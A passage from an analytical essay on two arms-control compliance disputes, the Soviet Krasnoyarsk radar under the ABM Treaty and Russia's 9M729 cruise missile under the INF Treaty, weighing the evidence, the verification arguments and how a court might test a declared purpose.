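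The technical evidence also suggested that the radar was not designed for battle management. Podvig gives the wavelength of the Pechora family as 1.5 to 2 metres, compared with about 0.1 metres or less for the radars of Moscow's missile defence. Long waves are good for detecting distant objects, but they give less accurate tracks, and nuclear explosions in the atmosphere more easily blind radars that use them. The antennas at Moscow leaned back by 25 or 30 degrees to follow warheads higher. No interceptors stood near Krasnoyarsk, and nothing protected the building against attack. Officials answered that the Soviet Union could add interceptors and protection later, or pass the radar's data to other radars closer to interceptors.

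Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, told the Senate in writing that analysts disagreed about whether radars like the one at Krasnoyarsk were suitable for missile defence, and that such radars were "potentially quite vulnerable" (Gordon, 1986, *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*). Lawrence Gershwin, another CIA official, said that the radar's data could feed a missile defence but that this did not mean the Soviet Union intended to build one nationwide.

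In *Krasnoyarsk radar*, a 1985 opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, the physicist Michael Lewis suggested a narrower military use. He thought the radar might help defend some Soviet missile fields against new, more accurate American submarine missiles. This is a possible motive, but it is not evidence that the Soviets acted on it, and nothing in the Soviet documents that have since come out supports it.

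### The counter-charge about Thule and Fylingdales

The Soviet Union had its own complaint, about US radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. The United States had early warning radars at both sites when it signed the ABM Treaty, and the treaty let it keep them. In July 1983, the same month US analysts found the Krasnoyarsk radar, the US Air Force ordered a large phased-array radar for Thule, which began operating in 1987. A similar order for Fylingdales followed in 1988.

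Soviet officials argued that the radars in Greenland and England were new early warning radars, and that neither place was on the periphery of American territory. The United States replied that it was only modernising radars the treaty already allowed. Soviet officials pointed out that the old radars were not phased-array radars, which the treaty specifically limited.

The Soviet complaint had some merit. In 1987 John Rhinelander, legal adviser to the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, proposed a scale from 0 for full compliance to 100 for the clearest possible violation. He put Thule at about 60 and Fylingdales at about 70. Sidney Graybeal, another member of the delegation, defended both radars. The American case was stronger on the treaty's aim than on its wording, because radars so far from the United States could do little to defend it against missiles.

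None of this made the Krasnoyarsk radar lawful. Its practical value to Moscow was as a bargaining chip. In October 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop building it if the United States gave up its plans for early warning radars at the other two sites, and Washington refused. The offer was hard to reconcile with the declared purpose. If the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking satellites, it had nothing in common with the two early warning radars, and the Soviet Union had no reason to give it up in exchange for them.

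### The visit of September 1987

In early September 1987 the Soviet Union let a group of Americans inside the Krasnoyarsk radar. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who wanted to reduce Soviet military secrecy, had won permission for the visit. The visitors were three Democratic congressmen (Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody), four congressional staff members and two scientists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say*. One of the staff members, Anthony Battista, was an electronics expert with the House Armed Services Committee. Hoffman adds that some journalists went too.

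They spent about four hours there and saw several floors of the receiver building and two of the transmitter building. They took about 1,000 photographs, more than two hours of video (Hoffman says one hour) and samples of the concrete. They found the construction shoddy and at least two years from completion, and saw no sign that the walls had been hardened to withstand a nuclear blast. Their hosts told them the radar was for tracking satellites.

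The delegation announced on its return that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time". State Department spokesman Charles Redman replied that its findings did not change the American conclusion, and warned against judging from a single visit just before a meeting of foreign ministers.

Redman had the stronger legal argument. The delegation reasoned that a radar that did not work was not yet "deployed". *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk*, an opinion piece published soon afterwards in the Los Angeles Times, pointed out that the treaty counted facilities under construction as well as finished ones. The American government also understood "deploy" to mean siting something at a particular place. The limits on radars were meant to give early notice, and they could not have done so if they applied only once a radar was switched on.

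The thin walls, ordinary windows and dependence on outside electricity found during the visit were strong evidence against battle management, stronger than satellite photographs could provide. A state that planned to run a nuclear battle from this building would presumably have built it to survive one. These features did not help to decide between early warning and satellite tracking, because neither job needs a hardened building.

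The visitors saw hardly any equipment, though more might have helped them judge what the radar was for. The opinion piece describes a hollow shell with nothing to send or receive radar signals. Corrugated metal that would have blocked radar waves covered the receiver, although a French satellite photograph from late 1986 had seemed to show a covering that would let them through. One electrical panel had empty holes where connectors should have been, and marks around the screw holes suggested that somebody had used them. The writer could not tell whether workers were still building the radar or had begun to strip it. The visitors spent four hours inside with cameras but found little new evidence of the radar's purpose.

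### What Soviet officials wrote to one another

The Soviet leadership's advisers already knew that the radar was meant to detect missiles. Vitaly Katayev, deputy head of the Central Committee's defence department, wrote an internal note on 24 December 1986 about a speech in which Gates had accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty. Katayev (1986) wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced inwards to cover the direction of a missile threat from the north-east. He added that Moscow had given the Americans "numerous explanations" about the radar's space role, which the Americans disputed.

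Katayev wrote his note almost nine months before the congressional visit. He cited the antenna's inward direction, which American analysts had also seen in their photographs. But he could also state, in half a sentence, what the antenna was meant to watch for. The Americans had been trying to establish this since 1983 by comparing tilts, maps and orbits.

On 21 November 1987 six senior officials signed a second document, a memorandum on how to handle the dispute, which is available in English as the National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*. The signatories included Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, and Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB. The officials suggested offering to halt work at Krasnoyarsk for more than a year if the United States did the same at its radar in Britain and agreed to talks.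 As "a measure of last resort", they suggested offering to dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries gave up for ten years their right to leave the ABM Treaty.

The six officials mentioned the "explanations" that their side had offered, but did not repeat or defend them, or argue that the radar was lawful. They then wrote that "all other" American accusations did not correspond to reality. This wording is not enough to establish a confession, since "other" may just mean the accusations they had not yet discussed. Katayev's note is much clearer evidence of what officials knew.

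### The offers to limit the radar

In the early summer of 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion piece, Soviet officials floated an unofficial proposal in the Danish press that would let them keep the building. They would limit the site's electricity supply and allow periodic inspections, so that the United States could be sure the radar could only track satellites. The United States did not respond.

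Limiting the radar's power made some technical sense. A radar that watches for an attack needs a lot of power because it has to search a wide stretch of sky continuously. Satellites follow predictable paths, so a radar that tracks known ones can point its beam where they should be. A power limit would therefore have reduced the radar's value for warning more than its value for tracking satellites, and an inspector could have measured the supply. But the reports give no figure for the proposed limit, so we can't tell how much warning ability would have remained. The Soviet Union could also have restored the power later, perhaps by installing only a bigger cable.

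On 23 October 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told the American secretary of state, George Shultz, that work at the site would stop for a year. Shultz replied that the United States would accept only dismantlement. In July 1988 Viktor Karpov, the Soviet foreign ministry's chief arms control official, publicly offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. His offer was close to the last resort in the November memorandum. Karpov still denied any violation and said the radar was for tracking "space objects".

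He was more candid in private. On 24 August 1988, at the start of a conference in Geneva to review the ABM Treaty, Karpov had lunch with William Burns, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to Burns's account in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Karpov said the Soviet side recognised that the radar was "in the wrong location". This amounted to giving up the claim that the radar was for tracking satellites, because the treaty did not restrict where satellite-tracking radars could be built.

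Karpov then offered a stricter version of the power limit. The Soviet Union would remove all of the radar's capabilities except tracking objects in space, for instance by fitting physical or electronic baffles that restricted the angle of its beam, and American inspectors could confirm the changes. The Soviets wanted to use the radar if possible because they had spent so much on it. Six days later he suggested that the two countries run it together to track objects in deep space.

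Burns refused both. He objected that joint operation would not restore the treaty's "lead time protection", the years of notice that each side had while the other was still building its radars. If the Krasnoyarsk buildings stayed up, the Soviet Union would have finished the slowest part of the work, and it could expel the Americans or remove the baffles much faster than it could build a new radar. This objection would have held even if the radar's new purpose had been genuine. Washington asked for both buildings to be demolished and their foundations destroyed with explosives, according to instructions published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*.

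The conference ended on 31 August without agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the United States had declared new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar came down. American officials had also debated whether to call the radar a "material breach", a legal finding that would have entitled the United States to suspend the treaty. Powell's memorandum shows that most thought the radar met the definition, but that some saw no advantage in saying so because no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty. In September, Gorbachev tried once more to save the building by proposing to turn it into an international centre for space research.

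### The admission and the demolition

In September 1989 Shevardnadze told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. The following month he told the Soviet parliament that building it was "an open violation" of the ABM Treaty, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out.

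Hoffman calls this explanation dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed the memorandum of November 1987. Katayev's note also shows that a well-informed official had described the violation in writing by the end of 1986. By October 1989 the Soviet leaders had probably known the truth for years, and had recently decided that good relations and new arms agreements mattered more than an unfinished radar. American satellites had supplied no decisive new evidence in the meantime.

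Construction stopped in October 1987, though sources disagree on the date. The Los Angeles Times gave October 1988 in its report on Shevardnadze's speech, but this is probably a slip of one year. In July 1988 the same newspaper had reported Karpov saying that work stopped the previous October. Powell's paper, also from July 1988, mentions some evidence that the halt was real, and Hoffman's date for Gorbachev's promise to Shultz is consistent with October 1987.

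The date of demolition is less certain. Some accounts give 1989, but that was only the year the Soviet Union promised to demolish the radar. American officials reported in February 1990 that dismantling had not begun, although the Soviet Union might have been preparing for it. Podvig gives only "after 1989". President Bush's annual compliance report to Congress still included material on the radar in February 1991 (Bush 1991, *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance*). Demolition therefore started in 1990 at the earliest, and the available sources don't show when it ended.

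### A clear violation of small military importance

David Hafemeister, a physicist who worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, separates two things that the American debate often ran together. In Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, he calls the radar a "clear-cut violation" that was nevertheless not militarily significant as a means of helping to shoot down American missiles. (He adds that there was a plan to turn it into a furniture factory.)

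Podvig's history suggests that the radar would not have mattered much for early warning either. The gap in radar coverage to the north-east remained after the Soviet Union gave up the radar. The only American missiles that could exploit the gap were the C-4 missiles on submarines in the Pacific. These were not accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, so they were an unlikely choice for a surprise attack meant to disarm the country.

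The Reagan administration answered that the radar was dangerous because of what it would make possible later. This was a reasonable argument for the rule, because if each side could build large radars wherever it liked and explain them afterwards, the treaty would no longer provide warning. The argument is weaker for this radar, which was the wrong kind for missile defence and had no interceptors near it.

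Hafemeister quotes a standard for verification from Paul Nitze, a senior American arms negotiator, who asked whether the United States would detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. The detection of the Krasnoyarsk radar easily met that standard. The photographic analysts estimated that the radar had been under construction for two to two and a half years when they found it, and the leaked American report said it was not expected to operate before 1988. The United States therefore had about five years to respond, although it took six to obtain a Soviet admission.

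## The 9M729 missile and the claim that it flew less than 500 kilometres

The 9M729 is a cruise missile carried in a tube on the back of a truck, which makes it much harder to observe than the Krasnoyarsk radar was. The Novator design bureau in Yekaterinburg developed it, and NATO calls it the SSC-8. For about four years Russia would not acknowledge that the missile existed. The dispute then turned to its range, which depended largely on the size of a fuel tank that no satellite could photograph.

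### The American complaint and the Russian denial

As early as 2008, American officials noticed Russian activities that worried them, and in late 2011 they began telling members of Congress, according to press reports that the Congressional Research Service collected. They first raised the matter with Russia in 2013. The State Department later said the United States had raised it more than 30 times, according to Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Says Russia Fired Treaty-Breaking Missile 23 Times*.

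In July 2014 the department published the accusation in its annual report on arms control compliance. It found that Russia had broken its promise not to possess, produce or flight-test a ground-launched cruise missile with a range capability of 500 to 5,500 km, or to possess or produce launchers for one. It did not name the missile, describe it or cite any evidence, so nobody outside the two governments could check the finding.

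Russia denied any violation, asked for more information and behaved as if it did not know which missile the United States meant. This became hard to believe as the Americans supplied more details. By 2017, according to the State Department's compliance reports, they had given Russia:

- the designation that Russia itself used for the chassis of the launcher truck;
- the names of the companies that developed and produced the missile and launcher;
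- the missile's test history, including the coordinates of the tests;
- an account of Russia's attempts to disguise the programme.

They had also ruled out the 9M728 (also called the R-500 or SSC-7), a shorter-range cruise missile that Russia fires from its Iskander launchers, and the RS-26, a ballistic missile. With a chassis number, a list of manufacturers and a set of coordinates, the Russian defence ministry could have identified the missile by asking Novator. The State Department did not publish the dates on which it handed over each item, so Russia's claim not to know which missile was meant may have been more credible in 2013 than by 2017.

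### What the United States kept secret

The public received much less information than Russia did. Until late 2018, American officials did not describe the test flights or estimate the missile's range more precisely than the treaty's limits of 500 and 5,500 km. They also did not explain how they had learned of the tests. Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, later suggested a reason when he said that Russia kept asking for information to find out how the United States had detected the violation. If Russia learned, for example, that the Americans were intercepting the data its missiles transmitted in flight, it could encrypt that data in later tests.

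Podvig, the historian of the Soviet radars, objected in 2017 that this could not justify so much secrecy. Russia already had the chassis number and the test coordinates, so it would learn nothing new from their publication. He was right about those items, but his argument does not apply to intercepted signals or satellite images, which the Americans may never have shown to Russia.

The secrecy made it harder for the United States to persuade others. Podvig wrote that people who attended American briefings for NATO allies told him the case had seemed weak. His account is second-hand, and NATO later backed the American finding, but for several years outside analysts had only fragments of information to work with.

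### A naval missile or an army missile

Podvig at first thought the missile was designed for ships or submarines and that Russia had fired it from the wrong kind of launcher on land. That would still have broken the treaty, but it would have been closer to a mistake at a test range than a decision to build a banned weapon. He gave three reasons. American officials had said the missile was not part of the Iskander system. The long-range cruise missiles Russia was known to be developing were about eight metres long, while the Iskander's were about six. Russia could also reach all of Europe with missiles at sea, so it had little need to break the treaty on land.

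The missile analyst Jeffrey Lewis disagreed, arguing in Arms Control Wonk's *Russian Cruise Missiles Revisited* (2015) that Russia had deliberately built a ground-launched weapon. His best evidence was the missile's name, because Russian designations that begin with 9M belong to army missiles. A Russian institute that makes guidance systems had also reported completing state trials of a ground-based system that included the 9M728, the 9M729 and a modernised variant, and the State Department had said that the missile had a launcher. Lewis therefore identified the 9M729 as the likely treaty-violating missile two years before the US government published the name.

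Lewis estimated the 9M729's range by comparing photographs. The 9M728 looked the same as a short-range export version of the Kalibr, Novator's naval cruise missile. If the 9M728 was a cut-down 9M729, just as the export missile was a cut-down Kalibr, then the 9M729 was probably similar to the full-range Kalibr. Russia gave the Kalibr's range as 2,000 to 2,500 km, so the 9M729 could probably fly about as far. Lewis called all this speculation. The range estimate was weaker than the argument from the army designation because it depended on his presumption that the 9M728 was a cut-down 9M729, and the designation argument did not.

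Lewis also pointed to an American precedent, the Gryphon, which was a ground-launched version of the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile. The INF Treaty required the United States to destroy its Gryphons, although the naval Tomahawks stayed legal. A Russian army missile based on the Kalibr would likewise be illegal, however closely it resembled a lawful missile on a ship.

By mid-2017 Podvig had moved towards this view and wrote that the violation was probably more than a technicality. He had heard that the information the Americans first gave Russia described two flights a few days apart, one from a fixed test launcher and one from a mobile launcher. He also saw that Russia could say the two missiles were different, perhaps because Novator had changed some parts or the designation, and the treaty did not explain how to tell one type of cruise missile from another.

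### The commission meetings and the naming of the missile

In October 2016 the United States called a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's body for discussing complaints. By then the press was reporting that Russia had built more of the missiles than a test programme would need. The delegates met in mid-November and each side raised its concerns, but neither changed its position. Russia apparently deployed the missile the next month, keeping one unit at the Kapustin Yar test range in the south of the country and moving another to a base elsewhere. In March 2017 General Paul Selva, the second most senior officer in the American military, confirmed the deployment.

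The commission met again in Geneva from 12 to 14 December 2017. A few days earlier, the Trump administration had announced that it would begin research on an American missile of the same class, which the treaty allowed as long as the missile wasn't built or tested. The delegates agreed that the treaty still played "an important role" and promised to preserve it. Russia again denied having tested the missile to a prohibited range. On 20 December the United States sanctioned two Russian companies for their part in the programme, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2018 analysis *Russian and US policies on the INF Treaty endanger arms control*.

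To resolve the dispute, SIPRI suggested that Americans visit the Russian missile units and Russians visit the American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. No such exchange took place before the treaty ended.

The United States published the name 9M729 in late 2017. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said it could not fly as far as 500 km. The change of position damaged Russia's credibility, because a government with a lawful missile could have said so in 2013 and supplied its dimensions. The change does not prove that the range was illegal, since Russia may have wanted to keep a new weapon secret. SIPRI also thought Russia might see political value in ambiguity.

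On 26 November 2018 Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, described the 9M729 as an upgraded missile for the Iskander system. He said that Russia had fired it to its maximum range at Kapustin Yar on 18 September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 km. By the time of that test, Russia had been answering American complaints for four years and had good reason to arrange a short flight. According to Coats, the main test programme had also ended by 2015, so a flight in 2017 could not show how far the missile had flown in earlier tests.

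### What the American account proved

A few days after Ryabkov spoke, Coats gave reporters his account of the long flights from a fixed launcher and the short ones from a mobile launcher. He said all the flights took place at the same site. Russia was developing and testing lawful cruise missiles there at the same time, and he thought it had expected them to hide the illegal one.

If Coats's facts were right, the 9M729 was illegal. The long flights established a range capability above 500 km, and the later short flights could not lower it under the treaty's rule for cruise missiles. The truck launches showed that the missile was for use on land.

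Russia could not rely on the treaty's exemption for test launchers, which covered only missiles that were not for ground-based use. According to Coats, Russia had developed the 9M729 for trucks from the beginning. If so, the missile never qualified, and every long flight was a violation, whatever the launcher looked like. If Novator had instead designed it for ships and the army had adopted it later, the long flights would have been lawful when they took place, and the violation would have begun when Russia fired the missile from a truck. The missile was illegal in both cases, but its original purpose affected when the violation began.

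Ryabkov's figure of 480 km would have mattered more if the 9M729 were a ballistic missile, because the treaty defined a ballistic missile's range by its longest test. Russia seems to have benefited from this rule with the Iskander's ballistic missile, the 9M723. The missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann writes in The Insider's *With neighbors like these* that Russia first tested the 9M723 below 500 km, which made it lawful, although he thinks it can almost certainly fly further.

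The weak point in the American case was the claim that both launchers had fired the same missile. Coats made this claim without publishing any photographs, measurements or flight data that would let others check it. Russia could have replied that the fixed launcher had fired a naval Kalibr and the truck had fired a different missile with a smaller fuel tank. According to Coats, however, Russia refused to answer any questions about the flights from the fixed launcher.

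An earlier American statement seems to conflict with Coats's account. In 2015 Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that Russia had flight-tested the missile "as a ground-launched cruise-missile system" to prohibited ranges. Most listeners would have understood this to mean long flights from the launcher that troops would use, but Coats described only short flights from that launcher. Both statements can be true if Gottemoeller counted the fixed launcher as a ground launcher, which was legally correct for a missile meant to be launched from trucks. Still, her wording made the evidence sound more direct than it was.

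SIPRI also argued that Russia would need landing areas in Kazakhstan to test longer-range missiles from Kapustin Yar, and that no public information showed the missile flying there. That argument holds for a missile that flies straight, but a cruise missile can turn. Under the treaty, a missile's range was the length of its path over the ground, so the 9M729 could have covered well over 500 km by flying loops inside a test range.

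### The Russian display of January 2019

On 4 December 2018 the American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. The two sides met in Geneva on 15 January 2019. According to press reports, Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not reach a prohibited range. In return, the United States would show that its Mk 41 launchers in Romania, which hold missile defence interceptors, could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and would accept only the destruction of the missile, its launchers and its supporting equipment.

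Russia went ahead with a public display near Moscow on 23 January. Officials showed the launch canister and the launcher truck, which carried four missiles instead of the older truck's two. They said the 9M729 was 0.53 metres longer than the 9M728 because it had a larger warhead and a new guidance system. They also said the fuel tank and engine were the same, so the heavier missile had a range of 480 km, against 490 km for the 9M728. The head of Russia's missile and artillery forces, Lieutenant General Mikhail Matveyevsky, said every surface-to-surface missile test at the site between 2008 and 2014 had stayed below the treaty's limit.

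Foreign military attachés and journalists attended, but no officials from the United States or other NATO countries did. The Americans called it a public relations event and said that displaying a canister on a stand could not resolve questions about range. They were right about the canister, which revealed at most the missile's outer dimensions. Visitors had to rely on a diagram and the Russian officials' statements for the size of the fuel tank. The flight that Russia had offered in Geneva would not have helped much either, because Russia would have decided how much fuel to load.

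Andrea Thompson, who led the American side in Geneva, went further and said that even an inspection of the missile would not let the United States "confirm the distance that missile can travel". This is less convincing, because the size of the tank and the engine's fuel consumption would have allowed a good estimate. A harder problem was that Russia could have shown the inspectors a missile specially prepared with a small tank. The inspectors could have reduced that risk by choosing several missiles at random from the units that had them, but nothing published about the talks suggests that either side proposed this.

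The demand for destruction also gave Russia no way to show that the missile was lawful. Even if it was, Russia would have had to destroy it to satisfy the United States. Thompson answered that destruction was the only remedy the Americans could confirm.

Podvig thought the Russian briefing had added information and that the United States should now say exactly which statement was false. Coats had said the missile flew well over 500 km at the site, while Matveyevsky had said no surface-to-surface missile there had exceeded the limit. Podvig noticed that the Russian table of tests contained no naval missiles, though Russia must have tested the Kalibr somewhere. Matveyevsky's Russian phrase literally meant "earth-to-earth", and Podvig could not tell whether it included naval missiles. If it did not, Matveyevsky's statement could have been literally true despite the long flights, because Russia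 could have recorded them as naval missile tests.

Neither government changed its position. On 2 February both suspended the treaty and the United States gave notice that it would withdraw.

### Russia's charges against the United States

Russia answered the 2014 finding with three accusations, as the Soviet Union had earlier responded with accusations about American radars in Greenland and England. It said the United States was breaking the treaty with its armed drones, its Mk 41 launchers and the target missiles it used in missile defence tests. Thomas Moore, a former arms control specialist on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff, replied to each accusation in Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014). He first pointed out that an American violation would not excuse a Russian one.

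Moore pointed out that Russia had accepted target missiles elsewhere. In the New START treaty of 2010, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, Russia had agreed to exempt five silos in California that the United States had converted for launching target missiles, and it had visited at least one of them in 2013. Moore also cited the INF Treaty's exemption for missiles that intercept objects above the ground, but this argument was weak because a target is not an interceptor. The treaty's separate clause on booster rockets for research was the better defence.

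Moore replied that Russia had named no drone model and had not proved that any drone was a "weapon-delivery vehicle" in the treaty's sense. This was not very persuasive, since an armed drone plainly delivers weapons. But the Russian complaint fitted the wording of the treaty's definition of a cruise missile better than its probable aim, because the negotiators were concerned with missiles that destroy themselves in the attack, and a drone normally flies home.

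Russia's strongest charge concerned the Mk 41 launcher at the Aegis Ashore site in Romania. Moore acknowledged that software changes could alter what the launcher did at sea, but replied that on land it would hold only interceptors. His reply described how the United States planned to use the launchers but did not establish what they could fire. The Pentagon's point about the launcher's test record was the better legal answer. Podvig thought the launchers were probably lawful, but noted that the United States was asking Russia to trust it about equipment hidden inside them, much as Russia was asking for trust about the missile.

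Later events gave the Russian worry some support. After the treaty ended, the US Army introduced Typhon, a ground-based system that uses a variant of the Mk 41 and can fire Tomahawks (Liang, 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). American engineers could therefore adapt this family of launchers to fire cruise missiles from land, but this doesn't show that the launchers in Romania could have done so without the same changes.

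In October 2020 President Putin proposed limited mutual inspections. American inspectors could check that Russia had no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic coast, and Russian inspectors could visit the missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. The inspections could have shown where some missiles were, but not their range. The United States later said it was willing to discuss transparency measures, but it left the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

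### Why Russia might have wanted the missile

Coats believed that Russia wanted to keep the United States bound by the treaty while it built missiles that could threaten Europe. SIPRI considered three other motives. Russia's neighbours to the south and east had missiles of this class, since the treaty did not bind them. NATO had stronger conventional forces. Russia also feared American missile defences in Europe, and longer-range cruise missiles could attack those sites from deep inside Russia. SIPRI found the last motive the most convincing, although Elanskiy, in the Urals, was an odd place to base missiles for that purpose.

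The military gain was probably modest. James Mattis, who became the American defence secretary in 2017, told senators that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", though he warned that tolerating it could weaken other agreements. Podvig also thought that Russia's growing force of naval Kalibrs mattered more to Europe. The modest gain makes it a little harder to understand why Russia would take the risk, though we cannot determine how far the missile flew from Russia's motives. One explanation is that Russia did not expect the Americans to connect the two sets of flights.

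### An estimate from the missile's dimensions

In 2025 Hoffmann tried to determine the 9M729's range without secret evidence. He started with Russia's figures. The 9M728 appears to share the 6.2-metre length of the Kalibr's export version, so the 9M729, which is 0.53 metres longer, would measure 6.73 metres. A drawing that the Russian state outlet Sputnik published in 2019 matched this length and gave a diameter of 51.3 cm. From the drawing, Hoffmann estimated that the missile had room for about 433 litres of fuel after allowing for the wings, air inlet, structure and pipes.

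He then assumed a dense missile fuel and the engine of the Kalibr family. Open sources give the engine's full thrust as about 449 kilograms-force, with 0.7 kg of fuel an hour for each kilogram-force. He assumed that the missile cruises at 800 km/h on 60 per cent of full thrust. The calculation is:

433 litres × 0.94 kg per litre ≈ 407 kg of fuel

449 × 0.7 × 0.60 ≈ 188 kg of fuel an hour

407 ÷ 188 ≈ 2.16 hours of flight

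2.16 hours × 800 km/h ≈ 1,728 km

Several of these inputs are guesses, and Hoffmann does not claim that the figure is exact. But the errors would have to be very large for the Russian claim to be true. At the same speed and fuel consumption, a flight of 500 km needs only about 118 kg of fuel, or 125 litres. To stay under 500 km, Russia would have had to fill less than a third of the space that Hoffmann thinks was available for fuel. A designer might do that to comply with a treaty, but it would be a strange choice for a new missile that was supposed to be an improvement.

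The method shows how much fuel the missile could hold, but it may have held less. Hoffmann acknowledges that the method also casts doubt on the 9M728. Even if the 9M729's extra 0.53 metres were all fuel tank, the shorter 9M728 would still have room for enough fuel to fly about 1,300 km on his assumptions. The United States never accused Russia over the 9M728. Either that missile was illegal too, or Russia gave it a small tank, in which case the outside dimensions are a poor guide to the range of both missiles.

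Hoffmann suggests that the 9M728 escaped controversy because Russia never tested it beyond 500 km. Without a long test, the United States had much less evidence against the missile, although the lack of a test did not make it lawful. The reported long flights of the 9M729 are therefore still an important part of the case against it. Hoffmann's estimate makes those reports more believable because it shows that a missile of this size could easily have flown that far.

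### The missile in Ukraine

After the treaty ended, Russia announced that it would not deploy missiles of this class in any region unless the United States did so first. NATO dismissed the promise because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. According to Liang, the United States told allies in 2019 that four battalions had the missile, and a fifth may have been added since. Russia dropped the promise on 4 August 2025.

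On 31 October 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed to Reuters that Russia had attacked Ukraine with the 9M729 in recent months (*Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty*, 2025). A second Ukrainian official said Russia had launched the missile 23 times since 21 August and twice in 2022. A military source said that one fired on 5 October had flown more than 1,200 km. If that is correct, it flew two and a half times the maximum range Russia had claimed.

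#### Who checked the reports

The missile of 5 October hit a house in Lapaiivka, a village near Lviv in western Ukraine. Reuters examined pictures of the debris and found two pieces marked 9M729. Lewis studied the pictures with other analysts and judged that the engine and other parts looked as he would expect. The War Zone's *Russia's Treaty-Busting Screwdriver Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine* (2025) still called the use of the missile likely but not certain. Douglas Barrie of the International Institute for Strategic Studies found the Ukrainian account plausible and put the missile's range above 2,000 km.

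Better evidence followed in February 2026. Reuters' *Images suggest Russia deployed 9M729 in Ukraine* (2026) describes ten pictures of fragments from four regions in western Ukraine, which Ukrainian law enforcement sources gave the news agency. Lewis said the pictures appeared to show the 9M729, and analysts at Janes, a defence intelligence company, thought it highly likely. A Reuters reporter also saw one marked fragment in person, but Reuters could not verify where or when the pictures were taken. One of the sources said Russia had fired at least four more of the missiles on 17 February.

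In May 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) treated the debris as confirmation that Russia had used the 9M729. UNN's *Russia struck Kyiv on May 24 with a rare 9M729 missile*, relying on an analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, reports that a missile with the same marking came down in the grounds of a school in Kyiv later that month. That attack is further evidence that Russia has used the missile but little evidence of its range, because Kyiv is well within 500 km of Russia.

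The evidence for the 1,200 km distance is weaker than the evidence for the missile's identity. Ukraine's General Prosecutor's Office repeated the figure in a written statement in November 2025, but the prosecutors and the original military source both work for a country at war with Russia, and no independent body has published a track of the flight. The place where the missile came down provides a partial check that does not depend on Ukrainian tracking. Lapaiivka is more than 600 km from Russian territory, so a 9M729 that reached it from Russia must have flown further than the treaty allowed. This would not follow if Russia had fired the missile from Belarus, which is much closer, but none of these reports mentions a launch from there.

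#### Whether it was the same missile

Even a confirmed flight of 1,200 km in 2025 would not strictly prove that the missiles Russia tested before 2015 could fly as far. Russia has been free to enlarge the missile's fuel tank since the treaty ended in August 2019, and the guidance institute's report that Lewis found had already mentioned a modernised variant. A 9M729 marking on a fragment does not show which version of the missile the fragment came from or when Novator built it.

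Still, the 9M729 probably always had a range above 500 km, which is a simpler explanation than a later redesign. The American account from 2018, the missile's outside dimensions and the reported flight in 2025 all point to a range well above 500 km. If Novator had extended the range later but kept the same outer shell, it would have needed room for much more fuel, so the original missile would have had a lot of space not used for fuel.

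The debris could narrow the question, especially tank sections from the oldest missiles and any manufacturing dates on the parts, because a missile built before August 2019 with a large tank would have been illegal when Novator made it. One fragment in the pictures carries the serial number 0274, but Reuters did not report its manufacturing date or a measurement of any tank.

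## How a court can test a declared purpose

No court ever ruled on the Krasnoyarsk radar or the 9M729 missile, because none had jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both states have consented. They can consent through a clause in the treaty they are arguing about, through general declarations that accept the Court's jurisdiction, or through a special agreement covering one dispute. Neither the ABM Treaty nor the INF Treaty had such a clause. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has ever made a general declaration, and the United States announced in 1985 that it was withdrawing its own. The two governments could have signed a special agreement, but they handled both disputes through their own commissions and talks between ministers.

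The Court has tested a declared purpose in a dispute about whaling, using a method that does not require finding a secret memorandum. That method would have worked fairly well on the radar and less well on the missile.

### What officials intend and what a design serves

An object's purpose can mean its intended purpose, what the officials who ordered it wanted it for, or its design purpose, the job its features suit. At Krasnoyarsk, Katayev's internal note was evidence of the intended purpose, and the tilt of the antennas was evidence of the design purpose. The two usually match, because engineers build what officials ask for. They can differ when officials want several things at once, disagree among themselves, or change their minds after construction starts.

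A court that required proof of intention would usually need the accused government's files. It would also have to decide whose intention counted. A Soviet official may sincerely have wanted the radar for tracking satellites, but it would be odd if one official's intention could make the radar lawful.

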